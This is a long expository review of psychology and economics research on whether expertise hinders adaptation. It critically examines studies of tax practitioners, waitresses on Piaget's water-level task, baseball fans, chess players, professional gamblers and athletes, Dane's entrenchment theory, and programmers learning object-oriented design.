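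According to Wiley, the new information concerned a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions, meaning deductions that businesses routinely claim, not the standard deduction for individual taxpayers. The following example of the reasoning involved is invented and simplifies the law. American businesses can normally deduct what they pay accountants and lawyers. A bakery pays an accountant to examine the books of a rival bakery it is buying, and a court refuses the deduction because it treats the fee as part of the purchase price. The new problem concerns a dentist who paid a lawyer to draw up the purchase of another dentist's practice. Going by the bakery case, the dentist cannot simply deduct the fee.

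A student who has just read about the bakery knows little else that could help with the question about the dentist, whereas a practitioner has deducted professional fees hundreds of times and can answer without thinking about bakeries.

In the first experiment, some people read a case analogous to the problem and others read one that was not. Transfer, measured as the difference between these groups, was small and about the same for practitioners as for students. On this evidence, experience neither helped nor hindered people in using the precedent.

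Marchant and colleagues then ran two more experiments to try to increase transfer. They had people process the case in the way the later problem would require, and gave them several analogous cases instead of one. This increased transfer among the students but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, reduced it among the practitioners.

To find out why, the researchers divided the practitioners' answers by experience. The less experienced practitioners had behaved as originally predicted. The more experienced ones had practised one rule so much that it had become routine. The extra help drew their attention to that rule, which then interfered with their use of the precedent. In the invented example, a person can't study the bakery case closely without thinking about the ordinary treatment of professional fees. This shows a student what the case is an exception to, but it may lead someone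 with twenty years of practice to apply the ordinary treatment out of habit.

In the consumer study by Wood and Lynch, by contrast, a cue that marked information as new helped knowledgeable people learn it. The help in the tax study may have backfired because it brought the old rule to mind without flagging the exception as something practitioners might not already know. Neither experiment was designed to test this explanation, so it is only a guess.

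The explanation based on routine is also less well supported than the result it explains. The opposite effects on students and practitioners appeared in both later experiments, so they are unlikely to be a fluke. But Marchant and colleagues divided the practitioners by experience only after seeing a result they had not predicted, and researchers who go back to their data can usually find some division that fits. Predicting the difference and then testing it in a new experiment would have been more convincing.

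### Did the practitioners do worse than the students?

Marchant and colleagues report that the help had opposite effects on the two groups. This alone does not mean that the practitioners ended up behind. The table shows the percentage of people who solve the problem correctly in two invented sets of results.

| | Unrelated case | Analogous case | Analogous case with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 30 | 50 |
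| Practitioners, first possibility | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Practitioners, second possibility | 50 | 60 | 55 |

In both possibilities, an analogous case without help raises success by 10 points for practitioners and students alike, and adding help increases the students' transfer to 30 points but reduces the practitioners'. With help, the practitioners end up far behind the students in the first possibility (20 per cent against 50) but are still ahead in the second (55 against 50).

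According to Wiley's account, the expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply correctly the new information they had just read. This reversal in transfer, which the experiments studied, appears in both rows of the table. Whether the practitioners also gave worse answers overall depends on what they would have answered without the precedent. For the practitioners as a whole, the evidence supports a reversal in the use of a new precedent, under conditions that brought an old rule to mind.

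It is less clear that the tax study shows a drop in performance like the one in bridge. Frensch and Sternberg could compare how people played before and after a rule changed. Marchant and colleagues compared people who had received help with people who had not, after everyone had read about the law. The practitioners failed to use something they had just read, rather than losing a skill they had shown earlier. The bridge players presumably knew which rule had changed and had to adjust their play, whereas the tax practitioners first had to see that the case applied.

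The practitioners were also experts in a weaker sense than the bridge players. Davis and Solomon point out that experience differs from expertise and, in accounting, is a poor guide to it. They say practice can make a tax accountant's research automatic, much as Anderson's theory describes, but learning which kinds of problem a routine suits also takes feedback.

Tax practitioners get little feedback on whether their answers are right. A senior colleague reviews a return soon after the accountant prepares it, but mainly checks that the accountant has followed the rules and could defend the result. The tax agency may examine the return within three years of filing, or not at all. Court rulings are rarer still and come more than two years after filing. Firms also keep and promote people for their ability to attract clients. An accountant could therefore spend two decades in tax practice and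 become very fast, but seldom find out which answers were wrong. Davis and Solomon conclude that years of experience are a questionable measure of expert performance in many accounting tasks, and that treating the two as equivalent may explain much of the inconsistency in earlier research.

Two of the four tax researchers, Garry Marchant and Urton Anderson, gave Davis and Solomon detailed comments on a draft of this argument, but their own study identified experts by their jobs. If some of the more experienced practitioners were not especially good at tax problems to begin with, the result is less evidence about expertise than about long repetition. It would still be worrying, since clients and courts also tend to identify experts by their jobs. It also suggests that the bridge players' recovery may not carry over to accounting, because a declarer knows at once when an endplay fails, while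 a practitioner who overlooks a precedent may find out years later or never.

### Testing surface and structure in 1993

Two years later the same four researchers asked what sort of resemblance makes people use a precedent. In the first study in *The Use of Analogy in Legal Argument* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1993), 63 graduate students and 38 experienced professionals each read and analysed three tax cases and then resolved a tax problem. A control group read three cases unrelated to the problem. The others read one unrelated case, one that resembled the problem only on the surface, and one that shared only its structure.

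If the problem were about the dentist buying another practice, the case of the bakery buying its rival would have the same structure. A case that was similar only on the surface might involve another dentist, who had paid a lawyer to collect unpaid bills from patients. That fee is an ordinary cost of running a practice, so a person who matched the cases because both involved a dentist and a lawyer would get the wrong answer.

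Both students and professionals relied heavily on the case that shared the problem's structure and hardly used the one that resembled it on the surface. The physics students, by contrast, had sorted mechanics problems by the objects in them. The graduate students may have done better because they had just analysed a case and so were not complete beginners. A decided case also usually comes with a reason for the decision, while a problem about an inclined plane doesn't name the principle that solves it.

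The professionals' success here indicates that experienced practitioners can see past the details of a precedent and apply its reasoning, so the failure in the 1991 experiments did not come from a general inability to learn from new cases. Interference from an old rule that the materials had brought to mind remains the best candidate explanation. The 1993 study was not designed to repeat that interference, and it shows neither a larger drop nor a reversal, so it is not evidence for or against entrenchment.

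The second study also considered people's goals. The researchers had 128 professionals and 146 students each read four cases, whose outcomes they varied, before resolving a new problem. Psychologists use the term pragmatic centrality for how much something matters to a person's goals, and in a tax dispute few things matter more than which side won. People's predictions about the new problem followed the outcomes of the cases they had read. They used the structurally similar case more when its outcome agreed with their prediction. Their use of the superficially similar case, which people in the first study had ignored, also varied with its outcome. Marchant and colleagues conclude that in an adversarial field, practical considerations can override similarity when people choose precedents.

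The 1991 result may reflect advocacy rather than rigid knowledge. Tax advisers work for their clients, and a precedent that takes away a deduction is bad for the client. The experienced practitioners may have understood the case perfectly well and looked for a reason not to follow it. The less experienced practitioners count somewhat against this reading, since they worked for the same kind of firm and used the cases as the researchers had predicted. Advocacy could explain the difference only if it grew with experience, which it might, since senior accountants spend more of their time with clients. An experiment could test this with a new precedent that ran against an old routine but was good for the client. Veterans should use such a precedent if they are acting as advocates and miss it if routine is holding them back.

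### How two studies became one

Researchers began merging the bridge and tax results early. Marchant and colleagues explained their 1991 finding by citing Frensch and Sternberg. They wrote that Frensch and Sternberg had demonstrated that this type of inflexibility is one of the drawbacks of expertise and comes from a large, complex knowledge base full of well-developed strategies. Practised knowledge did cause trouble in both studies. But the bridge experts' trouble was temporary and they kept winning, so their result is a weak precedent for tax practitioners who did worse than students.

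Seven years later Wiley listed the two studies side by side as examples of novices outperforming experts. Novices did so only in the tax study, and the rules changed only in the bridge study, at least if a changed rule means a new rule for everyone that replaces an old one. A reader could easily combine the two into a single finding that novices outperform experts when the rules change.

The tax study had changed a good deal in the retelling by 2019, when Trinh's *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* cited it as background on why experts are inflexible. The article is about whether humility makes healthcare professionals more flexible. It says that new tax rules interfered with the experts' reasoning and reduced their performance, while the students learned quickly and improved. Marchant and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite about the interference, which came from an old rule that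 the practitioners already knew. They found it only among the more experienced practitioners, and only in the experiments in which the researchers tried to help. They also measured whether students applied a case to a problem, not how quickly the students learned.

If new rules confuse experts, the remedy is to explain those rules better. Marchant and colleagues tried something close to that by having people work through the precedent more thoroughly and giving them more examples, and it made the practitioners do worse. If the old rule causes the trouble instead, it may be better to tell practitioners outright that it does not apply in these cases before they start on the problem.

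## 1995 to 2021: whether an altered game is still the expert's game

During the 1990s psychologists added two results to the bridge and tax studies. In one, waitresses and bartenders drew the water in a tilted glass less accurately than people who did not serve drinks for a living. In the other, baseball fans solved certain word puzzles less often than people who knew little about baseball. Experience seemed to be a disadvantage in both studies, but the researchers had not changed any rules, only given experienced people a task that resembled their own. Such results bear on changed rules only if the new task still belongs to the expert's field, and critics later doubted whether even altered bridge does.

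### Waitresses and the tilted glass

In the water-level task, devised by the psychologist Jean Piaget, a person sees a drawing of a tilted glass and draws the surface of the water inside it. The surface stays horizontal however the glass tilts, but up to 40 per cent of adults draw it more than five degrees off.

Hecht and Proffitt (1995), in *The Price of Expertise*, gave the task to six groups of 20 people in Munich. The waitresses worked at the Oktoberfest, where they carried up to five one-litre mugs in each hand through a crowded hall, and all had more than five years' experience. The bartenders had at least five. The comparison groups were housewives and bus drivers with similar schooling, and male and female students. Everyone drew the water's surface in a glass tilted 50 degrees, and a line within five degrees of horizontal counted as correct.

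| Group | Correct, out of 20 | Median error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Waitresses | 5 | 21.5 |
| Housewives | 6 | 11.5 |
| Bartenders | 8 | 12 |
| Bus drivers | 15 | 1 |
| Female students | 13 | 2.75 |
| Male students | 16 | 2.25 |

The waitresses and bartenders together got 32.5 per cent right, against 52.5 per cent for the housewives and bus drivers. Hecht and Proffitt attributed the gap to what people have to watch when they carry drinks. To avoid a spill, a waitress compares the beer with the rim of the mug and has no reason to compare it with the floor. People who judge a line against a tilted object tend to see "level" as leaning slightly the way the object leans, so the waitress's habit would produce this error. Among the waitresses, errors also increased with years on the job. Hecht and Proffitt believed this was the only documented case of performance declining with experience,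 although the tax study had appeared four years earlier.

The table supports the claim less firmly than the two percentages do. Of the eight extra correct answers in the comparison groups, seven came from the bus drivers and one from the housewives. In *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited*, Vasta, Rosenberg and colleagues (1997) repeated the study in North America with tighter controls. They compared bartenders, waiters and waitresses with salespeople and clerical workers of the same gender, age and education, and the people who served drinks were *more* accurate. Both studies had only about 20 people in each group, so either result could have been luck.

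Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026), in *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, went back to the Oktoberfest with a much larger sample. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and Hecht and Proffitt's team commented on the materials. After exclusions they had 200 servers and bartenders and 170 students and bus drivers. The experienced group got 59 per cent right and the others 51 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the average errors were almost identical (9.2 and 9.5 degrees). The study had a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

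Tenney and colleagues recruited few bus drivers, so students made up nine-tenths of the comparison group, which weakens the replication. But the 17 bus drivers they kept got 29 per cent right, while Hecht and Proffitt's 20 got 75 per cent, which suggests how much results can vary between such small groups. Tenney and colleagues also noticed that the servers seemed more concerned with getting heavy mugs to the table quickly than with spilling, which casts doubt on the explanation as well as the result.

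The best estimate is that carrying drinks for a living makes little or no difference to performance on the task. The waitresses should therefore no longer count as an example of inflexible experts, though people still cite them as one. Tenney and colleagues name Dane's 2010 article on entrenchment among those that mention the 1995 result but not the contrary one.

### Baseball fans and misleading words

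The baseball result is more reliable. It relies on a 1962 test by the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick, in which a person sees three words and must find a fourth that makes a familiar phrase with each. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese". *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (Wiley, 1997) describes two experiments from the dissertation behind the better-known 1998 article.

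Wiley wrote puzzles whose first word has a meaning in baseball, and showed each puzzle's three words one at a time. If the first two are "plate" and "broken", a baseball fan will probably think of "home", which fits both "home plate", where the batter stands, and "broken home". That is right if the third word is "rest" (rest home), but if it is "shot", the answer is "glass", which goes with all three words. Wiley also included neutral puzzles unrelated to baseball.

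In the first experiment, Wiley divided 24 undergraduates by their scores on a 45-question baseball quiz. The table gives the percentage of puzzles they solved.

| | Neutral puzzles | Baseball answer is right | Baseball answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew less baseball | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Knew more baseball | 50 | 38 | 15 |

The fans did as well as the others on the neutral puzzles and much worse on the misleading ones. Oddly, their knowledge did not help even when the baseball answer was correct.

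In a second experiment, Wiley gave half of the 40 participants a "memory task" that exposed them to the misleading phrases before they tried the puzzles. Without the task, fans solved 27 per cent of the misleading puzzles and people who knew little baseball solved 46 per cent. The task lowered the second group's rate to 32 per cent but did not hurt the fans, presumably because they already knew the phrases from baseball. When everyone tried the puzzles again, people who knew little baseball improved more if they had spent ten minutes on other tasks in between, while fans improved more if they tried again at once. Wiley suggests that a phrase somebody has just read fades during a break, whereas fans, because of what they know about baseball, think of the wrong answer again each time they see the word.

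The fans' reversal appeared in both experiments. But nobody in either one scored above 33 out of 45 on the quiz, so calling them experts is generous, and Wiley wrote the puzzles so that the baseball answer would fail. Wiley also cautioned that the results do not necessarily mean that experts get stuck on creative problems in their own field.

### The objection that a changed game is a new game

Bilalić and colleagues turned that caution into an objection to the whole line of research. They argued that waitresses are experts in serving drinks, not in drawing water levels. Someone who knows a lot about baseball may be an expert in a baseball quiz but not in Mednick's test. And changing the rules of bridge creates a new, similar game in which bridge experts are not experts. In every case, the original researchers had inferred inflexibility from people's difficulty in moving to a related but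 different domain.

This argument is persuasive for the waitresses and the baseball fans, but less so for bridge, where the altered game kept most of the old one and the existing experts went on winning. And if every change of rule makes a new game, no experiment could show whether experts cope well or badly with a changed rule. Yet a tax practitioner, for example, is still in the same profession the day after Congress disallows a deduction.

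The objection also explains larger drops better than it explains reversals. If altered bridge is new to everyone, experts lose more simply because they had more to lose, which fits the bridge results. But this doesn't explain why Wiley's fans started behind non-fans on puzzles in which nobody was an expert. Old knowledge can evidently do harm in a task that is new to everyone, and the objection shows only that such harm isn't a failure by experts at their own game.

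### Stuck inside one's own game

Bilalić and colleagues therefore tested chess players at ordinary chess. They showed experts a position that could be won by a famous five-move checkmate that young players all learn, or by a less familiar checkmate in three moves. The experts had unlimited time to find the shortest win. A second version of the position had one bishop on a different square, so that only the three-move win worked. Every expert who had missed the three-move win in the first version found it in the second, so they all had the knowledge they needed.

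To measure how much the famous checkmate hurt performance, Bilalić and colleagues gave weaker players only the second version. The table shows players' strength in standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average rated player. If ratings follow a bell curve, only about one player in 700 is three or more standard deviations above average.

| Experts who saw both solutions | Found the short win | Weaker players who saw only the short one | Found it |
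|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters (5 above) | 50% | Class A (2 above) | 63% |
| Masters (4 above) | 18% | Class B (1 above) | 13% |
| Candidate Masters (3 above) | 0% | Class C (average) | 0% |

The familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, whom they would normally beat every time. In a further experiment, on four positions more like those in real games, the drop was about the same.

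Stronger players suffered less. In the first experiment, all the grandmasters found the short win after seeing the famous one. On an easier position, all the experts found the better move, while average players got stuck on the familiar one. This may be because stronger players know the rarer solutions better. Bilalić and colleagues accept this, and argue that knowledge is an essential part of flexibility.

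These experts were clearly playing their own game, but its rules had not changed, and the familiar method still won, just as the long recipe still worked on Luchins's critical problems. A third experiment came closer to a changed rule. Bilalić and colleagues tested 12 specialists in one line of play, who all knew that a certain plan works but fails when one particular piece stands on a different square. The researchers showed them a position in which the piece stood on the bad square but other small changes made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters noticed this, and none of the other seven players did. Most players mentioned the right plan and then rejected it.

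Some of an expert's skill applies only to part of their own game. For *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), the same three psychologists tested chess experts who specialised in different openings, the early phase of a game that players study in detail. The experts remembered positions and solved problems from their own openings about as well as players one standard deviation stronger. They also considered fewer moves, and followed them further ahead, than they did in other openings.

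A player can do much worse in unfamiliar positions even when the rules stay the same and the player isn't rigid, so some of the bridge experts' trouble may have had this ordinary cause. But if an unfamiliar position is enough to make a new game, then a chess player starts a new game whenever the opponent picks a different opening, and calling altered bridge a new game no longer distinguishes it from everyday play.

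### When the scale decides who lost more

Most studies have to choose how to compare a loss from a high score with a loss from a low one. The chess experiments avoid this choice by comparing experts with weaker players who do equally well. If a rule change cuts an expert's success rate from 60 to 45 per cent and a novice's from 15 to 7, the expert loses 15 points and the novice 8, so in points the expert seems to have suffered more.

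Statisticians often prefer to compare odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The change divides the expert's odds by 1.83, from 60/40 (1.5) to 45/55 (0.82), and the novice's by 2.34, from 0.176 to 0.075. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns these divisions into subtractions and gives the log-odds scale. On that scale the expert loses 0.61 and the novice 0.85, so the same four scores now show a larger loss for the novice.

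Log-odds suit cases in which success depends on the gap between a player's skill and the difficulty of the task. A new rule that makes the game harder by the same amount for everyone lowers everyone's log-odds equally. If it lowers both players' log-odds by 0.61, the expert's success rate falls from 60 to 45 per cent, a loss of 15 percentage points, while the novice's falls from 15 to about 9 per cent, a loss of 6. A researcher who looked only at percentage points would conclude that experts adapt badly, even though the rule made the game harder by the same amount for both players.

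Log-odds aren't always the right scale either. For example, points are more natural if each success is worth the same amount of money. No scale helps with novices who were only guessing to begin with.

The problem doesn't arise when two groups start level or when their order reverses. Wiley's fans and non-fans each solved half of the neutral puzzles, but the fans solved 15 per cent of the misleading ones and the non-fans 40 per cent. The problem could affect the bridge experts' larger drop, because they started ahead and stayed ahead, and the summaries don't include the scores needed to calculate log-odds.

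Researchers can at least choose the scale before they see the data. Tenney and colleagues gave their participants a second puzzle, about the path of a canister dropped from a plane, and specified in advance that they would compare the two puzzles by differences in probability rather than log-odds. The choice did not affect the direction of the result, because the people who served drinks did slightly better than the others on the water puzzle and worse on the canister puzzle.

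### Same rules, different appearance

If a game is defined by its rules, it should remain the same game when only its appearance changes. Economists have tested a similar idea by asking professionals to play laboratory games that resemble their work.

Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, used two games that reward unpredictability. In one, Four-Card Barry, two players each choose one of four cards and reveal them together, and the combination decides who wins. The best strategy is to play one card 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent, in no detectable order, because a clever opponent can exploit any other pattern. Poker players ought to be good at this, since they have to vary their play so that opponents can't read them. So should soccer players, because a goalkeeper can anticipate a kicker who always shoots penalties to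 the left.

Levitt and colleagues recruited 130 people at the 2006 World Series of Poker, 32 from three American professional soccer clubs, a group of professional bridge players, and 46 students. Most played 150 rounds against each other for money. None of the groups came close to the best strategy, and the poker players came no closer than the students or the bridge players, whose game rarely calls for randomness. Poker players did no better against a computer, even after reading that it would take advantage of their mistakes. None of the soccer players mentioned penalty kicks when asked what the card game reminded them of.

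An earlier study by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had found the opposite: soccer players used almost exactly the best strategy. Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016), in *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, note that another economist later reanalysed those data and disagreed, and that such studies usually assume the professionals' expertise without measuring it. For instance, construction executives in a laboratory auction bid too low as often as undergraduates did, for contracts whose costs nobody knew exactly. The researchers guessed that the executives had rules of thumb that worked only on the job. Interviews later showed that they bid too low on the job as well, so they had no relevant skill to lose. They could afford to bid too low because their industry lets a builder amend or cancel an unprofitable bid after winning the contract.

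Green and colleagues therefore started with a skill they could measure. The sports network ESPN had asked its basketball writers, analysts and executives to predict playoff series, where the first team to win four games goes through. They estimated a team's chance of winning each game and its chance of winning the series. The estimates for the games imply a figure for the series. If the result of one game doesn't affect the next, a team with a 60 per cent chance in every game has about a 71 per cent chance of winning the series. The experts' estimates for the series were typically 5 percentage points away from what their estimates for the games implied, compared with 10 points for ESPN's readers.

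Months later, the experts received a puzzle about seven jars, each holding 100 black and red marbles. They had to give the chance that at least four marbles would be black if one were drawn from each jar. Green and colleagues had filled the jars to match each expert's own predictions, so that a jar with 60 black marbles stood for a game with a 60 per cent chance of a win. The right answer was the same as in basketball, but the experts' answers were on average twice as inconsistent. In a final puzzle, every jar had 95 black marbles, and most of the experts answered 95 per cent, although the correct figure is above 99.98 per cent.

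The experts took their time and improved over the first four sets of jars, so they were probably trying. But the jar task differed from the basketball task in ways that may matter. In basketball, the experts estimated the chances for each game themselves and may have believed that one game affects the next, while in the jar task they read the chances off the jars. The readers didn't do the jar task, so the study can't show whether experts lost more than novices.

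It does show that experts can lose a lot from a pure surface change. Every good answer in basketball is still a good answer when "game" becomes "jar" and "win" becomes "black marble". The forecasters' skill seems to have depended on thinking about teams and games rather than on a general understanding of how the chances combine. According to the new-game objection, the rules determine whether two games are the same, but keeping the rules the same was not enough to preserve these experts' skill.

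### Brittleness in degrees

In the philosophy paper *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, Kilov (2021) takes a more flexible view of where a field ends. Kilov argues that expertise is brittle to varying degrees. Some experts may cope with unusual situations in their field but fail when the field changes slightly, and others may do the reverse. Kilov defines a domain as the situations that people can reach by following the rules of an activity, usually counting only those that matter in realistic performance. Not every new rule creates a new domain, since the rules of chess have changed over time. But if the rules change enough, or if the situations that matter shift too far, experts can lose their standing without any change in their abilities. Kilov's example is a chess player who relies on one opening until somebody finds an answer to it and everyone learns it.

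This is a fairly good reply to the claim that any changed game is a new game. An altered version of bridge can still be mostly the same game, so experts in the original can keep most of their expertise. The work on openings also suggests roughly how much the chess player in the example would lose. If specialised knowledge is worth about one standard deviation, a master four standard deviations above the average would fall to about three, a painful loss, but would still be an expert.

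Kilov's account gives less support to the claim that experts are rigid. If people lose their standing while their abilities stay the same, the field is what changed. Brittleness in this sense is a poor fit between a skill and a task, whereas entrenchment means that a person's old knowledge keeps getting in the way. Kilov in effect acknowledges the difference by taking no position on what causes the failures.

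Some of the evidence is also weaker than Kilov's summary suggests. Kilov writes that bridge experts generally suffered more than novices from any rule change, but Sternberg's account limits this to deep changes. Kilov also cites a study in which expert soccer players' performance fell more than novices' when they had to memorise words while dribbling, which, as Kilov admits, no soccer match requires.

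Defining a domain by its rules also fits the marbles and some of Kilov's other examples badly. In one, neither surgeons' years of practice nor the number of keyhole operations they had done predicted their performance on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery. An expert's domain seems to include how things look and feel during practice as well as which actions work.

Degrees of change would be more useful if researchers measured them. They could write several versions of bridge, each turning more of the old good plays into bad ones, and have experts and novices play them all. If experts fell behind novices at some degree of change, their old knowledge would be doing more harm than good at that point, whether or not the game still counted as bridge.

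## 2001 to 2020: the theory of cognitive entrenchment and professionals facing real change

The experiments on bridge, tax and baseball suggested that an expert's old knowledge can get in the way, but they did not explain why it hinders some experts more than others. Dane proposed an explanation in 2010. Over the same two decades, other researchers studied programmers, cardiologists and bank directors whose work was changing. Their evidence bears more directly on how professions cope with change than experiments with card games do, but it is harder to interpret. A cardiologist who keeps using a device after a warning may be stuck in a habit, may earn more by using it, or may have read the warning and found it unconvincing.

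### What Dane proposed

Dane's article is theoretical and reports no new experiment. It defines entrenchment by how stable a person's schemas are, not by how much the person knows. Someone who knows a great deal about tax but revises that knowledge every week would therefore be less entrenched than someone who knows very little and never revises it.

In practice, schemas tend to grow in size and stability together. As Trinh summarises the theory, people's schemas become larger, more detailed, more accurate and more interrelated as they gain expertise, and repeated use also makes them more stable. In a passage that Phan and Ngu quote, Dane says more cautiously that this stability "may emerge, at least in part," from how often experts use their schemas.

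According to theories of automatization, frequent use should have this effect because each success strengthens the response that produced it. The connections within a schema may also matter. Changing the lead rule in bridge disrupted the expert's endplays and bidding as well, while a beginner who knows only the rule itself can simply replace it.

Dane argued that entrenchment makes experts less flexible in solving problems, adapting to change and generating ideas. A tax adviser might overlook a cheaper way to arrange a sale because the usual way works, keep claiming a deduction that Congress has disallowed, or suggest only small variations on existing services when the firm asks for new ones. An expert can have one of these problems without the others, so evidence of one is weak evidence of the others. For example, the baseball fans' trouble with misleading words is relevant to generating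 ideas, but hardly relevant to whether a fan could get used to a new rule about stealing bases.

Dane mainly wanted to show that experts can avoid these costs. In Dane's account, entrenchment depends on people's surroundings and attention as well as their expertise. Experts should be less entrenched if they work in a field that keeps changing, or if they spend some of their attention outside it. A tax adviser in a country that rewrites its tax code every few years never uses one version for long. That adviser also has reason to expect more changes, and so should notice them sooner. An adviser who also teaches history uses the tax schema less often and has another way of thinking to fall back on.

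The claim about changing fields is hard to test because change should loosen an expert's schemas but also make any remaining rigidity more harmful. Experts might do badly in a turbulent industry because they are entrenched, or do well because the turbulence has kept them flexible, and either result would seem to fit the theory. A proper test would separate the changes people have already experienced from the change they now face. For example, it could give the same new tax rule at the same time to two groups of equally experienced advisers, one used to a stable tax code and the other to a code that changed often.

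A test would also have to measure stability separately from its supposed effects. If the only sign that experts are entrenched is that they fail to adapt, entrenchment can't explain the failure. Researchers could ask experts to sort the same problems by similarity several months apart, measure how much the groupings had changed, and then change a rule. Trinh wrote in 2019 that no study had tested either of Dane's conditions or measured cognitive entrenchment in an organisation.

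Loose use of the term makes the problem worse. Phan and Ngu reasonably argue that sticking with a familiar method saves mental effort and can be efficient, which is surely true while a field stays the same. But their examples of entrenchment include a student who insists on majoring in history, which she likes and is good at, although her family thinks the job prospects are poor. Nothing in the example suggests that her knowledge of history is slow to change. If every refusal to change one's mind counts as entrenchment, almost no evidence could show the theory to be wrong.

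### Protecting a reputation

Trinh attributes experts' inflexibility to motive. People listen to advisers who sound confident and consistent, so experts have a reputation to protect and may come to care more about looking competent than about learning, which psychologists call a performance goal orientation. An expert with this motive might understand a new method but avoid it for fear of being clumsy in front of colleagues. Trinh also describes a different explanation from Ericsson, whose definition of expertise stresses reproducible performance. Ericsson thought that people stop improving when their skills become automatic, and that the best performers prevent this by deliberately seeking harder tasks and feedback.

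To test the idea about reputation, Trinh surveyed employees of a large health organisation in the American Midwest and asked their colleagues to rate them. After excluding employees who had too few ratings or whose raters disagreed too much, Trinh had 57 employees and 118 raters. For one measure of flexibility, employees considered eight situations, such as starting something new, and ranked four responses to each: relying on feelings, imagining possibilities, analysing, and being practical. The more their rankings varied between situations, the more flexible Trinh considered them.

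People who rated their own expertise more highly varied their rankings less. The correlation was −0.28, so self-rated expertise accounted for about 8 per cent of the differences in flexibility. Yet the same people rated themselves as more adaptable at work. Colleagues' ratings of participants' expertise were almost unrelated to the participants' own ratings (a correlation of 0.10) and to how much they varied their rankings.

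The evidence about motive is no clearer. People who considered themselves experts did care more about performing well, and this was associated with lower adaptability in their own ratings but higher adaptability in their colleagues' ratings. It had no effect on the rankings. Trinh also found signs that humility helps, but colleagues' ratings of a person's humility and adaptability correlated at 0.91, which suggests that the colleagues were mostly recording whether they thought well of the person.

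Trinh thought that the rankings might be the most accurate measure because they are harder to inflate. But a pharmacist who analyses the problem in all eight situations would score as inflexible, even though this may be the right way to do the job. The rules of the employees' work did not change during the study. It had no novices, and the average employee had nearly 19 years of working experience and scored 6.4 out of 7 on self-rated expertise. The study shows how hard flexibility is to measure by questionnaire, but it provides very little evidence for or against entrenchment.

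### Programmers who had to think in objects

Computer programmers went through a more definite change when businesses moved from procedural to object-oriented programming. A procedural program is a series of steps, grouped into subroutines, that operate on data. An object-oriented program combines data with the operations that belong to it in units called objects, and sorts similar objects into classes. In a procedural payroll program, one subroutine might go through a list of staff and calculate everyone's pay. In an object-oriented version, each employee would be an object with its own procedure for calculating pay, and hourly and salaried staff would belong to different classes.

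Armstrong and Hardgrave (2007), in *Understanding Mindshift Learning*, sorted the concepts of object-oriented programming by how developers trained in the older approach perceived them. Novel concepts were new to the developers, carryover concepts were familiar and meant much the same as before, and changed concepts resembled something they knew but had a different meaning. Developers scored higher on tests of the concepts they saw as novel or carried over than on those they saw as changed. Armstrong and Hardgrave concluded that the developers' existing knowledge had interfered with their learning.

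The developers struggled more with the changed concepts than with the novel ones, and this is some of the best evidence in the field for negative transfer. If age, reputation or reluctance to retrain had been the cause, they should have struggled at least as much with the novel concepts. Inattention might explain part of the difference, since people are more likely to skim a page that looks familiar. The changed concepts may also have been harder in themselves, and beginners' scores on the same concepts would help to settle that.

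Armstrong and Hardgrave compared concepts, not experts and novices, so their finding doesn't show that experts' performance drops more than novices' or falls below it. It does suggest looking for such a reversal among the changed concepts. Suppose a course covers ten concepts of each kind, and experienced developers score 80 per cent on those carried over, 60 on the novel ones and 40 on the changed ones. Beginners, to whom everything is new, score 50 on all of them. The experienced developers are ahead overall, with an average of 60, but behind on the changed concepts. Researchers would therefore find that experience helps if they tested only overall knowledge, but that novices outperform experts if they tested only the changed concepts.

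The mistakes in a separate study seem to have come from an old schema. The University of Arkansas' *Teaching the Old Dog New Tricks* describes how Armstrong, with James and Kay Nelson, followed 148 procedural developers through retraining. The developers got stuck on what an object is, what its attributes are, and how objects combine into a system. They thought about subroutines when they should have been thinking about classes of objects. Armstrong attributed this to a tendency to fall back on what one knows best.

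In getting developers past the plateau at the basic idea of an object, the time they spent mattered most. By the time they were combining objects into systems, the number of different projects they had completed mattered more. This mildly supports the idea that varied practice keeps people flexible, although abler developers may also have completed more projects. Nelson, Armstrong and Nelson (2009), in *Patterns of Transition*, also found that developers may go through a series of changes in thinking rather than have a single moment of insight.

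Armstrong did not think companies should replace the veterans with new recruits. The veterans knew the business the software served, such as how a particular company pays its staff or bills its customers, and the new programming methods left that knowledge intact.

### People who stop reading the instructions

People may also fail to learn something new because they assume they already know it, as knowledgeable consumers apparently did when they read about a new allergy medicine. Wood and Lynch (2002) studied these consumers in *Prior Knowledge and Complacency in New Product Learning* to find out whether old knowledge distorts what people learn or just makes them pay less attention.

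In their first study, some students read a booklet about allergy medicines and others read one about whitening teeth. Everyone then read a brochure for an invented antihistamine called Certizol. Some of its instructions matched those of existing medicines, and others contradicted them. Finally, the students took a quiz on how many times a day to take Certizol, whether to take it with food, and what to avoid. Wood and Lynch excluded 65 of their 188 students because they had suffered from allergies and might already have known about the medicines.

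In all three of their studies, the knowledgeable people learned less unless something prompted them to try. A reason to try hard helped when it came before they read the brochure, but not when it came just before the quiz. This suggests that they had skimmed the brochure, since trying harder at the quiz could not help them recall what they had never taken in. If they had read it carefully and later confused it with what they knew of other medicines, a reason to try hard just before the quiz might have helped them sort out their memories. The third study found the same pattern among people whose knowledge came from using such products, which matters because ten minutes with a booklet is not enough to make someone an expert.

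Inattention is, in principle, much easier to cure than entrenchment, but it is hard to find a signal that people notice. The brochure showed the new medicine to some students as a skin patch and to others as an ordinary pill, and this made no difference to anything Wood and Lynch measured. An unfamiliar appearance apparently doesn't always make people read about a product as if it were new.

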